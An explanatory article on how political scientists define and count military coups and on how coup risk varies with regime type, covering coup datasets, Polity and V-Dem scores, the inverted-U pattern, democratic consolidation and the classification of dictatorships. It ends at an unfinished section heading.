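# Regime Type, Personalist Rule and the Risk of Military Coups

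## What a coup is and how coup risk is measured

A coup d'état is a seizure of power from inside the state. Army officers, or less often ministers or police commanders, try to remove the head of government and install themselves or someone they choose. Unlike a revolution or a civil war, a coup needs few people and is often bloodless.

Since 1950 Bolivia has had 23 coup attempts and Argentina 20, while South Africa has had none. Political scientists often trace part of this difference to the kind of government a country has. Mixed regimes, which combine democratic and autocratic features, are considered prone to coups, as are personalist dictatorships, in which one person controls policy and appointments without restraint from a party or the army. Scholars usually rate consolidated democracies, which observers judge unlikely to revert to autocracy, as much safer, along with party-based autocracies,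 in which a ruling party controls access to office. Researchers need to calculate coup rates to test this claim, and the number of coups they count depends heavily on how they define a coup.

### The definition and its edges

Much of the statistical work uses a list that the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne began at the University of Kentucky. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) reviewed 14 earlier sources, found that these mixed coups with mutinies, assassinations and civil wars, and proposed a single definition. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive.

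The people who attempt a coup must belong to the state, but they need not be soldiers. Half of the earlier definitions counted only attempts by the armed forces or security services. Powell and Thyne object that civilians in government often start a coup and the army decides afterwards whether to back it, so a definition limited to soldiers would tend to include successful coups and miss failed ones. They cite Senegal in 1962, where Prime Minister Mamadou Dia's attempt failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Foreign powers may help, as the CIA did in Iran in 1953, but they may not lead, so the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979 counts as an invasion rather than a coup.

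The target of a coup must be the chief executive. Military pressure forced out the cabinet of Argentina's President Frondizi in 1959, but Frondizi stayed, so this does not count as a coup. The act must also be illegal, which excludes the Thai general who advised his prime minister to step down in 2008. Finally, the act must be overt, meaning that someone visibly moves to take power. An allegation that first surfaces at a trial is not enough. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths.

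An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators seize and hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that the one-week threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to asking whether the plotters installed the government they wanted. Researchers would then have to know the plotters' real aims, and coup leaders nearly always say they want democracy.

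Some events that resemble coup attempts show what the definition excludes. In October 2000, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged conspiracy. Nobody had yet moved against the president, so this was a foiled plot, not an attempt. In South Korea, thousands of students protested and rioted in March 1960, and President Syngman Rhee eventually resigned, but no one inside his government tried to seize power. The FMLN, a Salvadoran guerrilla movement, launched a major offensive in 1981 and urged soldiers to defect. No part of the government joined the offensive, so it was a rebellion.

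The least obvious exclusion is the self-coup, an illegal move by a sitting leader to stay in office or greatly enlarge his own power. Khaled el-Azm became premier of Syria in 1962 by a lawful vote of the assembly, then dissolved parliament and tried to take powers that the constitution did not give him. This does not count as a coup because he was already the executive and was not trying to unseat one. Powell and Thyne removed 52 events of this kind from their list. The exclusion matters particularly for the study of personalist rule, since a ruler who strips his colleagues of power adds to the coup count only if they respond with a coup attempt.

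### Leaders, ruling coalitions and regimes

Removing a leader in a coup may change little. The leader depends on a ruling coalition, the insiders who keep him in office and share in decisions. Both operate within a regime, the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy and how leaders are chosen. A reshuffling coup replaces the leader but leaves the ruling coalition in place, while a regime-change coup also removes the coalition and its rules.

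Argentina, under military rule since 1966, had two reshuffling coups. Fellow officers removed General Juan Carlos Onganía in 1970 and his successor, General Roberto Levingston, in 1971, and after each coup the military went on choosing the president. In Egypt and Libya, by contrast, coups changed the group that supplied rulers from a royal family to a circle of officers. The Free Officers, a secret group of mostly middle-ranking soldiers, forced out King Farouk of Egypt in 1952 and abolished the monarchy within a year. Muammar Gaddafi and his fellow officers overthrew King Idris of Libya in 1969 and also abolished the monarchy.

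Researchers can usually sort successful coups in this way after the event. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, a study of how autocrats lose power, lists 78 successful coups under autocracy from 1970 to 2006, divided almost evenly between the two types. Failed attempts are harder to classify because the coder has to imagine what would have followed a success, as two cases from Haiti show. In April 1970 Colonel Octave Cayard took three Coast Guard ships and shelled the palace of François Duvalier. Duvalier had shut Cayard's service out of power, and a government under Cayard would probably have excluded the Duvalier family, so the appendix lists the attempt as a failed regime-change coup. In April 1989 four officers kidnapped the ruling general, Prosper Avril, and offered the presidency to another general, who refused it. The appendix lists this attempt as a failed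 reshuffling coup. According to the appendix, such decisions can involve subjective judgement, so any finding about one type of failed coup depends partly on how coders classified the attempts.

### The datasets and where their counts diverge

Powell and Thyne built their list by merging the 14 sources and checking the candidates against newspapers and other records. They discarded more than 800 events, including 171 for which they found no evidence that anything had happened, 167 that involved no overt attempt, and 153 that were insurgent fighting. They kept 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

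Two other datasets cover the world over a similar period. *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced Colpus, which adds information on who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and whether they meant to preserve or change the ruling coalition. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois maintains the other dataset, which is by far the largest of the three.

| Dataset | Period | Events | What it counts |
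|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, first release | 1950–2010 | 457 | Overt attempts by state insiders, failed or successful |
| The same list, extended | 1950–2023 | 491 | As above |
| Colpus | From 1946, over 75 years | Over 582 | Coup attempts, sorted by type |
| Cline Center | 1945 to early 2026 | 1,161 | 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups, 281 conspiracies |

The Colpus figure comes from the same team's two-volume *Historical Dictionary of Modern Coups d'État* (2022), which covers 108 countries. The Cline figures come from the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*.

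Conspiracies explain only part of the gap. Without them, the Cline list still has 880 events, compared with 491 on the narrower list, and a few extra years at either end cannot account for the rest. The Cline Center also accepts a wider range of actors, including rebels, and counts self-coups, which it calls auto-coups. It classifies the events of 6 January 2021 at the United States Capitol as both an auto-coup and a "dissident coup". According to the Cline Center's version history, a recent update added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had examined and rejected, and a later one added 47 from Colpus. The Center for Systemic Peace, whose list is one of the 14 that Powell and Thyne merged, likewise records plots and alleged coups as well as actual attempts.

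The stricter lists also disagree. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* starts from Powell and Thyne's events but requires that at least one perpetrator be a serving member of the military and that the target be the regime's actual leader, not a figurehead. It therefore excludes the fall of Bokassa in the Central African Republic in 1979, which French paratroopers brought about, and the fall of Najibullah's government in Afghanistan in 1992. Powell and Thyne give the killing of Rwanda's President Habyarimana in April 1994 as an example of an assassination from outside the government, and therefore not a coup, but the appendix lists his removal as a successful reshuffling coup.

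The counts are still useful. Successful coups are hard to miss because they put a new person in charge, so most of the errors concern failed coups and plots. Governments have reason to invent plots as a pretext for repression, and a failed attempt in a country with few foreign reporters may never be recorded. Powell and Thyne took 77 per cent of their citations from the *New York Times*. To look for bias, they checked whether the events they could not verify were concentrated in particular regions or decades. The share of unverified events was highest in the regions that Western media cover least, though the differences were not statistically significant. This is reassuring about regions and decades, but it does not settle whether closed dictatorships hide more failed coups than open governments do, which is the bias that would matter most in a comparison of regimes.

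### The base rate

The usual unit in coup statistics is the country-year, which is one country observed for one year. The coup rate is the number of attempts divided by the number of country-years. Powell and Thyne list 491 attempts from 1950 to 2023, 245 of them successful, in over 12,000 country-years. That is a rate of about 4 per cent, or roughly one attempt per country every 25 years. The share of country-years with any attempt is slightly lower because some countries have had several in one year; the Powell and Thyne codebook allows for up to four.

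The frequency of coup attempts has varied widely over time and between regions. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with twelve successful coups in 1963 and twelve more in 1966, and rose again in the mid-1970s and early 1990s before a long decline. Of the 457 attempts up to 2010, Africa had 169, the Americas 145 and Europe 12. A regime type that was common in Africa in the 1960s will therefore have a high coup rate whether or not it makes coups more likely.

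The list has grown by a handful of events since 2023. Soldiers took power in Madagascar in October 2025 and in Guinea-Bissau the following month. Elements of Benin's armed forces tried to take power on 7 December 2025 but failed (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes 2026, *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap*). allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts 11 successful takeovers and five failures in Africa since 2020. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov 2026), which uses Powell and Thyne's data, also counts 11 coups from 2020 to 2025.

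Niger's entry for August 2026 shows how uncertain a recent classification can be. Soldiers attacked the airport in the capital and fought loyalist units until the junta, with Russian help, drove them back. Asadu (2026), in *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta*, reported a mutiny. Cascais and Barry (2026), in *Niger's failed coup exposes cracks in the military*, called it a coup, and the Egmont Institute (2026) titled its piece *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* The classification depends on whether the soldiers meant to remove the head of the junta or to press complaints about pay and equipment. Powell and Thyne have tentatively entered it as an attempt. Kikiowo (2026), in *Why Africa Should Brace Itself for More Coups in 2026 and Beyond*, mentions a reported attempt in Burkina Faso on 3 January 2026 that may have been only a plot.

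Adding Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau, Benin and Niger to the 2023 total gives at least 495 attempts and 247 successes by early October 2026. These are unofficial running totals, and Powell and Thyne have announced "substantial revisions" to the data. The rate stays at about 4 per cent either way.

### The plotter's calculation

Scholars often explain why attempts are rare with a simple model of the choice that a potential plotter faces. Let *p* be his chance of success, *B* what he gains if he succeeds, and *C* what he loses if he fails, which may be his career, his freedom or his life. The expected payoff is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and he should act only if it is positive:

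*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

The condition can be rearranged as *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). Suppose a colonel values a successful coup at 100 and a failed one at a loss of 150. He will attempt a coup only if its chance of success is above 150/250, or 60 per cent. At 55 per cent, his expected loss of 67.5 exceeds his expected gain of 55, so he does not attempt it, but at 65 per cent the expected gain is 65 and the expected loss is 52.5, so he does.

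The model assumes that an officer who does nothing loses nothing, which is often false. If the colonel expects to lose 20 in a purge, success would leave him 120 better off than waiting, and failure only 130 worse off. The threshold falls to 130/250, or 52 per cent, so the colonel who held back at 55 per cent now acts. Idi Amin was in roughly this position in January 1971, when he overthrew President Milton Obote, who was trying to remove him from his command.

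No one can measure *B* and *C* precisely, and *p* is largely a guess about what other people will do. Plotters have to work in secret, so they can sound out only a few units beforehand, and the rest of the army will tend to join whichever side seems likely to win. The model is useful because it separates the ways a regime could affect coups. For instance, a rival armed force loyal to the ruler lowers *p*, and regularly shooting failed plotters raises *C*.

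It also warns against reading too much into the success rate. About half of all attempts succeed, but this does not show that plotters require even odds. If every plotter demanded better than even odds and judged them correctly, clearly more than half of attempts would succeed. Some plotters must be acting on worse odds, because the prize is large or waiting is dangerous, or else they overrate their chances. Plotters also tend to drop hopeless schemes, so the success rate describes only the coups that somebody thought worth trying. A ruler who makes coups much harder may therefore see far fewer attempts while the share that succeed hardly changes.

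### Attempts, successes and the risk of losing office

Countries can rank quite differently by attempted coups than by successful ones. Powell and Thyne's list to 2023 has 13 attempts each for Haiti and Venezuela, of which nine succeeded in Haiti and none in Venezuela. The two countries look similar by their rate of attempts, but an attempt was far more likely to succeed in Haiti.

A leader's overall risk of removal includes more than coups. If *a* is the number of attempts per country-year, *s* the share that succeed and *o* the yearly rate of removal by every other route, the total is *as* + *o*. For the world since 1950, *as* is about 0.04 × 0.5, or 2 per cent a year. The rate *o* varies widely. In an established democracy it is large, because voters routinely remove leaders, while *a* is close to zero. A dictator may face a small *o* for decades before an uprising or an invasion removes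 him. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports from Archigos, a database of political leaders, that coups made up more than half of about 145 irregular exits from office between 1945 and 2015. The rest, a substantial minority, would not appear in any coup dataset. A finding that some kind of ruler stays in power longer therefore does not by itself show that he faces fewer coup attempts.

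## Mixed regimes and consolidated democracies

Researchers comparing coup rates across types of government have often used a numerical scale called Polity to separate democracies, autocracies and the mixed regimes between them. Whether coups cluster in the middle of that scale depends partly on the criteria for a middle score.

### Scoring regimes

*Polity IV Project* (Marshall, Gurr and Jaggers 2013) lists six components that coders assess for each country and year. Three concern the choice of the chief executive: whether it follows settled rules, whether candidates compete, and who is eligible. A fourth covers the limits on the executive's power. The last two cover how far stable groups organize political participation and how freely they compete.

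Coders turn these judgements into up to ten points for democracy and up to ten for autocracy. The Polity score is the democracy total minus the autocracy total, so it runs from −10 to +10. A country can earn both kinds of points, and many mixed regimes reach the middle of the scale this way.

The United States is a recent and disputable example. The Center for Systemic Peace, which maintains the scale, scores the country at 0 from 20 January 2025. The country receives three democracy points for competitive elections. The coders judged executive power to be unlimited, which adds three autocracy points, and political competition to be factional and partly restricted, which adds one point to each side. Each side therefore totals four, and the score is the difference between them. If the coders had judged the president to be fully constrained, the country would have received four democracy points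 instead of the three autocracy points, and that one judgement would have raised its score by seven points, to +7.

By the usual cut-offs, given in E-International Relations, Polity scores from −10 to −6 indicate an autocracy and scores from 6 to 10 a democracy. Mixed regimes, which the Polity project calls anocracies, are "closed" from −5 to −1 and "open" from 0 to 5. Seven of 15 West African countries passed through all four bands between 1958 and 2018, so a middling score often reflects a stage in a country's history rather than a lasting type of government. The published scores end in 2018 because the project lost its US government funding in early 2020.

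The main alternative comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on about 3,000 country experts. Its Polyarchy index runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully a country has clean elections, a wide franchise, and freedom to organize and speak. V-Dem also sorts countries into four classes. In a closed autocracy, citizens cannot choose their government in multiparty elections. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they are not free and fair. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections, and a liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the executive. Electoral autocracy comes closest to a mixed regime, although weak electoral democracies can also fall in Polity's middle bands.

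### The inverted U

The standard claim is that coup risk follows an inverted U, low in harsh autocracies, highest in the middle of the scale and low again in full democracies.

Much of the evidence for an inverted U concerns kinds of upheaval other than coups. Gurr found in 1974 that consistently democratic or autocratic systems lasted longer than mixed ones, but a political system can end without a coup. *Regime Type and Political Destabilization in Cross-National Perspective* finds an inverted U for instability in general. It also finds that consistent autocracies were less stable than consolidated democracies, a gap that was only marginally significant from 1946 to 1991 and grew much wider from 1992 to 2014. Instability in this sense covers far more than coups, so the result is weak evidence about coup rates.

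Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) offer a more direct test in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*. They recorded how more than 1,900 regimes ended between 1789 and 2016. Their best-known result is that regimes with intermediate levels of democracy break down most often. That result covers every kind of ending, including invasion and reform from above, but they also tested coups separately, using 12,404 country-years.

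For this they used a logit model, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event. They related a country's Polyarchy score in one year to the odds of a regime-ending coup in the next, while allowing for income, economic growth, population, the age of the regime, and differences between regions and years. If *D* is the Polyarchy score, democracy contributes this amount to the logarithm of the odds:

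7.308*D* − 10.566*D*²

The expression rises and then falls, with a peak at *D* = 7.308/(2 × 10.566), or about 0.35. Both terms are statistically significant. Djuve and colleagues don't report coup rates for each category, but the coefficients in their formula give the relative odds at any score. The table's baseline is a harsh autocracy with a score of 0.1.

| Polyarchy score | Odds of a regime-ending coup, relative to a score of 0.1 |
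|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.35 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 |

A mixed regime at the peak has about twice the odds of a coup as a harsh autocracy and about 26 times the odds of a strong democracy at 0.9. A country at 0.6, which many people would call a democracy, is hardly safer than the harsh autocracy. On these estimates, the large difference is between strong democracies and all other regimes. The exact figures at the top of the scale deserve some caution, because a squared term forces the curve to fall symmetrically on either side of its peak.

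The outcome also excludes failed coup attempts and reshuffling coups, which replace the leader but keep the ruling coalition. If officers in harsh autocracies mostly replace one general with another, the left side of the curve will understate the risk of coups there. Djuve and colleagues treat two juntas with different rules as separate regimes, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

*When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt 2016) is the broadest test covering coup attempts of all kinds. It uses monthly data on 465 attempts in 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 causes proposed by earlier writers, running over three million regressions with different combinations of controls. They called a factor robust if at least 90 per cent of the distribution of its estimated effect lay on one side of zero. Democracy did not meet this threshold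 and, if anything, democracies seemed slightly more prone to coups than autocracies.

This does not refute the inverted U, because their yes-or-no measure of democracy records only whether contested elections fill the main offices and whether incumbents leave when they lose. Suppose that 40 closed autocracies have a coup rate of 3 per cent, 30 strong democracies a rate of 1 per cent and 30 mixed regimes a rate of 9 per cent. If the measure puts ten of the mixed regimes with the autocracies and 20 with the democracies, both groups will have a rate of 4.2 per cent, which hides the much higher rate among mixed regimes.

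Bodea, Elbadawi and Houle (2017), in *Do Civil Wars, Coups and Riots Have the Same Structural Determinants?*, examined the three outcomes separately with data from 1950 onwards. According to Djuve and colleagues, the study found that certain types of mixed regime have more coups and riots. The type matters because countries can reach the middle of a regime scale in very different ways.

The spread of mixed regimes in recent decades did not bring a matching rise in coups, which does not fit a simple version of the claim that such regimes are more prone to them. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* puts the number of anocracies at 30 in 1989 and 55 more recently, and suggests that more anocracy probably makes coups more likely. Yet coups became much rarer after the early 1990s. Other changes, such as Western pressure on coup-makers, may have outweighed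 the effect of regime type.

### Why mixed regimes might invite coups

Scholars usually attribute the inverted U to the weaknesses of mixed regimes. These regimes hold elections that could remove a ruler, but the losers have little reason to trust the count, and a disputed result gives the army a chance to intervene as arbiter. Their governments are also too open to monitor and punish rivals as a harsh autocracy would, and they lack the public legitimacy that might make officers ashamed to attempt a coup or lead soldiers to disobey them.

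There is fairly good evidence that coup attempts against democracies cluster around elections. Bell and Powell, in Good Authority's *Turkey's coup attempt was unusual* (2016), looked at 16 coup attempts against democracies over the preceding ten years and found that about half came within six months of an election for the country's highest office. If such elections take place every four or five years, a window of six months on either side covers 20 to 25 per cent of the time. By chance alone, three or four of the 16 attempts would fall in that window, but about eight did.

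Sixteen cases is a small sample, and Bell and Powell classed all the targets as democracies, though some, such as Egypt in 2013, had only just begun to hold competitive elections. The timing does not show that officers distrusted the count. They may have expected an honest result they disliked, or objected to an incumbent's attempts to rig the next vote. Ieraci and Battera (2023), in *They Shoot Rulers*, add that coups are less likely, or more likely to fail, where elections are regular and governments change hands fairly often. This suggests that the danger comes from elections whose losers cannot rely on having another chance to win.

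The argument that repression deters plotters is weaker, because Gassebner and colleagues found that governments which repress their citizens face more coup attempts. Part of the explanation may be that governments become repressive when they are threatened. Repressing the public is also different from watching the officer corps, and only the surveillance of officers bears directly on a plot. Still, the result fits the plotter's calculation described earlier, since an officer who expects to be purged may attempt a coup even when his chance of success is lower than he would otherwise accept.

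Legitimacy is the hardest part to test, because researchers often infer it from the events they want to explain. Bell and Powell note that Egypt's President Morsi faced mass protests before the army removed him, and that Thai protesters asked for the coup of 2014. But in Turkey in 2016, President Erdoğan had recently won an election convincingly, and the public did not support the plotters. These cases suggest that popularity protects an elected leader, but they do not show that mixed regimes are generally less popular than closed autocracies. The rulers of closed autocracies may be just as unpopular but give the public fewer ways to say so.

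### What a middling score measures

A more basic objection is that the middle of the Polity scale contains violent countries partly because coders placed them there for being violent. *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War* (Vreeland 2008) raised this objection to research that had found anocracies, the regimes in the middle of the scale, especially prone to civil war. Polity's two components on political participation include a category for factional politics. The coding guide described competition in this category as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent", and added that extreme cases could take the form of rival governments or civil war. Studies that used the Polity score to predict civil war were therefore partly circular, because civil war could itself affect a country's score.

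Vreeland removed the two participation components from the scale and kept those on how the executive is chosen and how its power is limited. With this change, he no longer found a link between the middle of the scale and civil war.

The coding of the United States shows how factional politics moves a score toward the middle of the scale. In 2016 the Center for Systemic Peace changed its code for American political competition to "factional", and this alone lowered the score from +10 to +8. The same change would move a country from +7 to +5, and so from democracy to open anocracy, even if its election rules and the limits on its executive stayed the same.

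Vreeland's finding does not automatically apply to coups, because the definition of factionalism mentions civil war but not coups. But Gassebner and colleagues found that strikes, purges and government crises are associated with coups, so a measure that reflects unrest will probably reflect some coup risk too. Past coups also affect the score directly. When a leader has seized power by force, coders treat the choice of the executive as unregulated, which adds no points to either the democracy or the autocracy score. A dictator who took power in a coup can therefore score no lower than −7, while a hereditary ruler with the same powers can score −10. If both loosen their control slightly, the first regime may be classed as a closed anocracy while the second is still classed as an autocracy. Because countries with past coups tend to have more of them, this coding makes the middle of the scale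 look more coup-prone than mixed institutions alone would make it.

Periods of collapse and transition create a separate problem. Polity's coders give these years special codes, but many researchers use a revised score, POLITY2, which replaces most of the codes with ordinary numbers. A year in which central authority has collapsed receives a 0, the same score as a settled anocracy. Transition years receive evenly spaced scores between those before and after the transition, regardless of what happened in each year. If a country moves from −6 to +6 with three transition years in between, those years receive −3, 0 and +3. Years of foreign occupation remain missing.

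Plümper and Neumayer (2010), in *The Level of Democracy during Interregnum Periods*, object to these conversions. Our World in Data avoids them by leaving all the specially coded years out of its regime categories, but this discards some of the years in which power was most in dispute. It is also unclear which way the conversions bias the coup rate in the middle of the scale. Transition years may raise it, while years of collapse may lower it, because a country without a government offers plotters little to seize.

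Even a sound measure of regime type can misclassify the government that a coup targeted if researchers record it only once a year. In Fiji, an election in April 1987 brought a new government to power, and the army overthrew it in May. Year-end scores miss that government, because the 1986 score describes its predecessor and the 1987 score describes what followed the coup. Gassebner and colleagues therefore recoded the regime type in every year with a coup to reflect the government in office when the coup happened.

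The inverted U also appears when democracy is measured with Polyarchy, which has no component for factional politics and no rule that assigns a middling score when government collapses. Using this index, Djuve and colleagues still found a clear peak in regime-ending coups. They measured democracy a year before the outcome, so the coup itself could not lower the score used to predict it. Political violence can still affect Polyarchy scores, because experts consider violence and intimidation when they judge whether elections were clean. But Vreeland's objection does not refute the coup finding as it did the civil war finding. The evidence is weaker for coup attempts in general, because Djuve and colleagues counted only coups that brought down a regime.

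### Attempts and successes against democracies

Democracies might be easier to overthrow if they restrain their leaders from jailing rivals. Bell (2016), in *Coup d'État and Democracy*, tested this by comparing democracies with civilian autocracies. He found that democracies were about half as likely to use coup-related repression. They faced coup attempts about as often, but attempts against them were nearly twice as likely to succeed.

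Bell argues that constitutional limits prevent an elected leader from arresting or dismissing rivals at will, so rivals have less reason to strike first. The same limits also leave the leader more vulnerable if they do. These two effects roughly cancel out in the number of coup attempts, but the leader's vulnerability makes attempts more likely to succeed.

The colonel in the earlier example needed a 60 per cent chance of success when his position was secure, but only 52 per cent when he feared a purge. Officers in democracies are closer to the first situation. They can wait for favourable odds, so the attempts they do make should succeed more often.

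If coup attempts are equally common in democracies and autocracies but more likely to succeed in democracies, successful coups would be more common in democracies. For example, if both groups had an attempt rate of 4 per cent a year, and 35 per cent of attempts succeeded in autocracies and 70 per cent in democracies, the yearly rates of successful coups would be 1.4 and 2.8 per cent. This may be compatible with the very low odds for strong democracies in the table above, because Bell treats democracies as a single group. In the table, the odds at a score of 0.5 are about 20 times those at 0.9, so his group may contain many countries with almost no risk and a smaller number with a high risk. He also left military regimes out of the comparison, and they may have more coups than other autocracies.

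*Prospective Impact of Expected Coup Outcomes on Coup Attempts*, a set of slides for an unpublished paper, however, reports similar success rates across regime types. It argues that plotters act only when they expect to win. If they required the same odds everywhere, attempts would succeed equally often against weak and strong governments, but weak governments would face more of them. Bell's result is more persuasive because he used several datasets, but this selection could also distort it, since nobody observes how the abandoned plots would have fared.

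Bell and Powell also report that nearly two-thirds of the leaders removed by coups between 2000 and 2016 led democracies. This share depends partly on how many democracies there were. By most counts, more than half the world's countries were democracies in those years, so the share is only somewhat higher than it would be if successful coups were equally likely in democracies and other countries. The share rose mainly because coup attempts against autocracies had fallen sharply.

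### New democracies and old ones

Among democracies, coup risk is concentrated in the young ones. Cho (2015), in *The Armed Forces and the Fate of Emerging Democracies*, cites research by Harkness on 40 transitions to democracy in Africa after the Cold War, 20 of which were followed by a military coup within four years. Those 40 countries had at most 160 country-years in that period, so their coup rate was at least 12.5 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent worldwide since 1950. Part of the difference reflects geography, because Africa has had more coups than other regions. In cross-national tests, Cho also finds that coup risk increases after large moves toward democracy on the Polity scale.

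South Korea's first democratic government lasted less than a year. Protests over a rigged vice-presidential election brought it to power in 1960, but the president and prime minister quarrelled over policy, the economy struggled, and officers overthrew the government in May 1961. The army again halted a move toward democracy in 1980 but accepted one in 1987. Cho attributes such differences largely to how the previous regime organized and controlled its soldiers.

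Egypt's officers had particularly large interests to protect. President Hosni Mubarak had kept them loyal with money and privileges, and by one estimate the army came to control up to 40 per cent of the economy. Mass protests forced him out in 2011. The generals who took over tried to reduce the powers of the presidency before Mubarak's elected successor, Morsi, took office, and the army removed Morsi in 2013. A new government can promise to leave the army's privileges alone, but officers cannot be sure it will keep the promise once its hold on power is secure, so they may prefer to act while they are still strong.

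Many mixed regimes are new, and their newness could explain part of the inverted U. For civil war, *Changing lanes or stuck in the middle* finds that anocracies are most at risk in their first years, which suggests that recent change matters as well as mixed institutions. Djuve and colleagues allowed for regime age and still found a peak in the middle, so newness is unlikely to be the whole explanation for coups. Moving away from democracy may also raise coup risk. In a forecasting model described in LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, declines in electoral democracy go with higher coup risk, especially in regimes between democracy and autocracy.

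Officers in old democracies have several reasons not to attempt a coup. Most have never served under any other system, and they expect their colleagues to obey the government. A plotter who shares that expectation will think he has almost no chance of success, and because nobody attempts a coup, the expectation persists. An officer who dislikes the government can wait for the next election without fearing for his career. If he seized power, the country's courts, civil servants and trading partners might refuse to deal with him. Old democracies also tend to be rich, and wealth may account for some of their safety.

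Older democracies have fewer coups, but this could be because coups have already removed the vulnerable ones from the group, even if no democracy becomes safer with age. Suppose 100 countries become democratic in the same year. Half face no risk of a successful coup, and the other half face a constant risk of 10 per cent a year. At the start, the average risk is 5 per cent. After ten years, about 17 of the vulnerable democracies remain, and the average risk among all survivors is 2.6 per cent. After 20 years, about six remain, and the average is 1.1 per cent.

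### When is a democracy consolidated?

Observers usually call a democracy consolidated because of its age, its wealth or its record, which includes whether it has had coups. If a country counts as consolidated because it has not had coups, it is true by definition that consolidated democracies rarely have them, and consolidation cannot explain why.

The claim that consolidated democracies are safe from coups is circular, and impossible to disprove, if a country no longer counts as consolidated once a coup is attempted there. Two supposedly safe democracies, Chile and Venezuela, could be reclassified in this way. Chile had been under constitutional government for four decades when the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973. Venezuela had been a democracy since 1958, and many observers regarded it as one of the most secure in Latin America until officers twice tried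 to overthrow its government in 1992.

The absence of coups is also only partial evidence that a democracy will last. Marinov and Goemans (2013) describe coups as the single most important cause of the downfall of democratic governments. Cho, however, draws on other work to argue that many democracies founded since the Cold War have failed because elected incumbents abused their power. A president who takes over the courts and rigs the next election may end a democracy without military involvement.

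Spain in 1981 is a hard case for any definition of a consolidated democracy. The dictator Francisco Franco had died in 1975. The country held free elections in 1977, adopted a democratic constitution in 1978 and soon scored near the top of the Polity scale. On 23 February 1981, while parliament was voting on a new prime minister, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 Civil Guards stormed the chamber and took the deputies hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets. King Juan Carlos telephoned senior commanders and then appeared on television in uniform to order the army to uphold the constitution. The other garrisons stayed loyal, and Tejero surrendered the next day.

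The plotters acted despite Spain's high democracy score, and anyone relying on the score alone would have underestimated the danger. The age of Spain's democracy was a better indicator of the risk, since the country had been holding free elections for less than four years and its senior officers had made their careers under Franco. The outcome also depended heavily on what a few commanders believed the king wanted. If more of them had joined in the first hours, the coup might have succeeded, and textbooks might now describe the failure of Spain's new democracy as predictable.

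Researchers can avoid the circularity by defining consolidation in advance by a rule that does not mention coups. Under the political scientist Samuel Huntington's "two-turnover test", a democracy is consolidated once the winners of its first election have lost power peacefully to another party, and that party has also given up power after losing an election. In Spain, the centrists who won in 1977 lost to the Socialists in 1982, and the Socialists lost to the conservatives in 1996, so the country was not consolidated until then. The test correctly marks Spain as vulnerable in 1981, when officers attempted a coup, but it also marks Spain as vulnerable for the next 15 years, when there were no further attempts.

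## Military, party and personalist regimes and their coup rates

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, found that juntas and one-man dictatorships receive similar scores on Polity, a scale of democracy, and that both usually score somewhat higher than party regimes and monarchies. Researchers therefore cannot use such a scale to distinguish the two, and have to sort dictatorships by who holds power to compare their coup rates.

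### Who controls policy, appointments and the security forces

Geddes and colleagues classify dictatorships by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and senior officials, and the security forces. In a dominant-party regime, or party-based autocracy, a ruling party controls them. In a military regime, a group of officers controls them and can restrain the ruler. In a monarchy, a royal family has control, and in a personalist dictatorship, one man and a narrow circle around him do. The ruler's own profession does not determine the category, because a general heads a military regime if he has to bargain with other generals but a personalist one if he can ignore them.

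Coders cannot observe this bargaining directly, so they classify each regime by combining facts that indicate who would win. These include who commands the security apparatus and whether the ruler has had other officers killed or jailed.

Geddes published the first version of the classification in 1999 to test whether different kinds of dictatorship break down in different ways. It left out monarchies and any dictatorship that lasted less than three years. The later version includes both and adds two rarer types. In an oligarchy, leaders compete in elections but most people cannot vote, as in South Africa before 1994. Under indirect military rule, elected civilians hold office while the army bans popular parties or dictates important policies.

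Many dictatorships fit more than one description, so the dataset has hybrid categories. Egypt before 2011, for example, is a dominant-party hybrid. Geddes and colleagues describe personalist and party rule as the ends of a continuum that they have to choose where to divide. When they need a simpler scheme, they count party hybrids and oligarchies as party regimes, and military-personalist hybrids and indirect military rule as military regimes. This leaves only the pure cases in the personalist category, which affects the coup rates for every type.

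The dataset covers 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010, in countries that had more than a million people in 2009. It has separate codes for foreign occupation, provisional governments that oversee a transition to democracy, and countries without a central government. Researchers can leave these years out rather than treat a collapsed state, for example, as a kind of dictatorship.

### Four regimes classified

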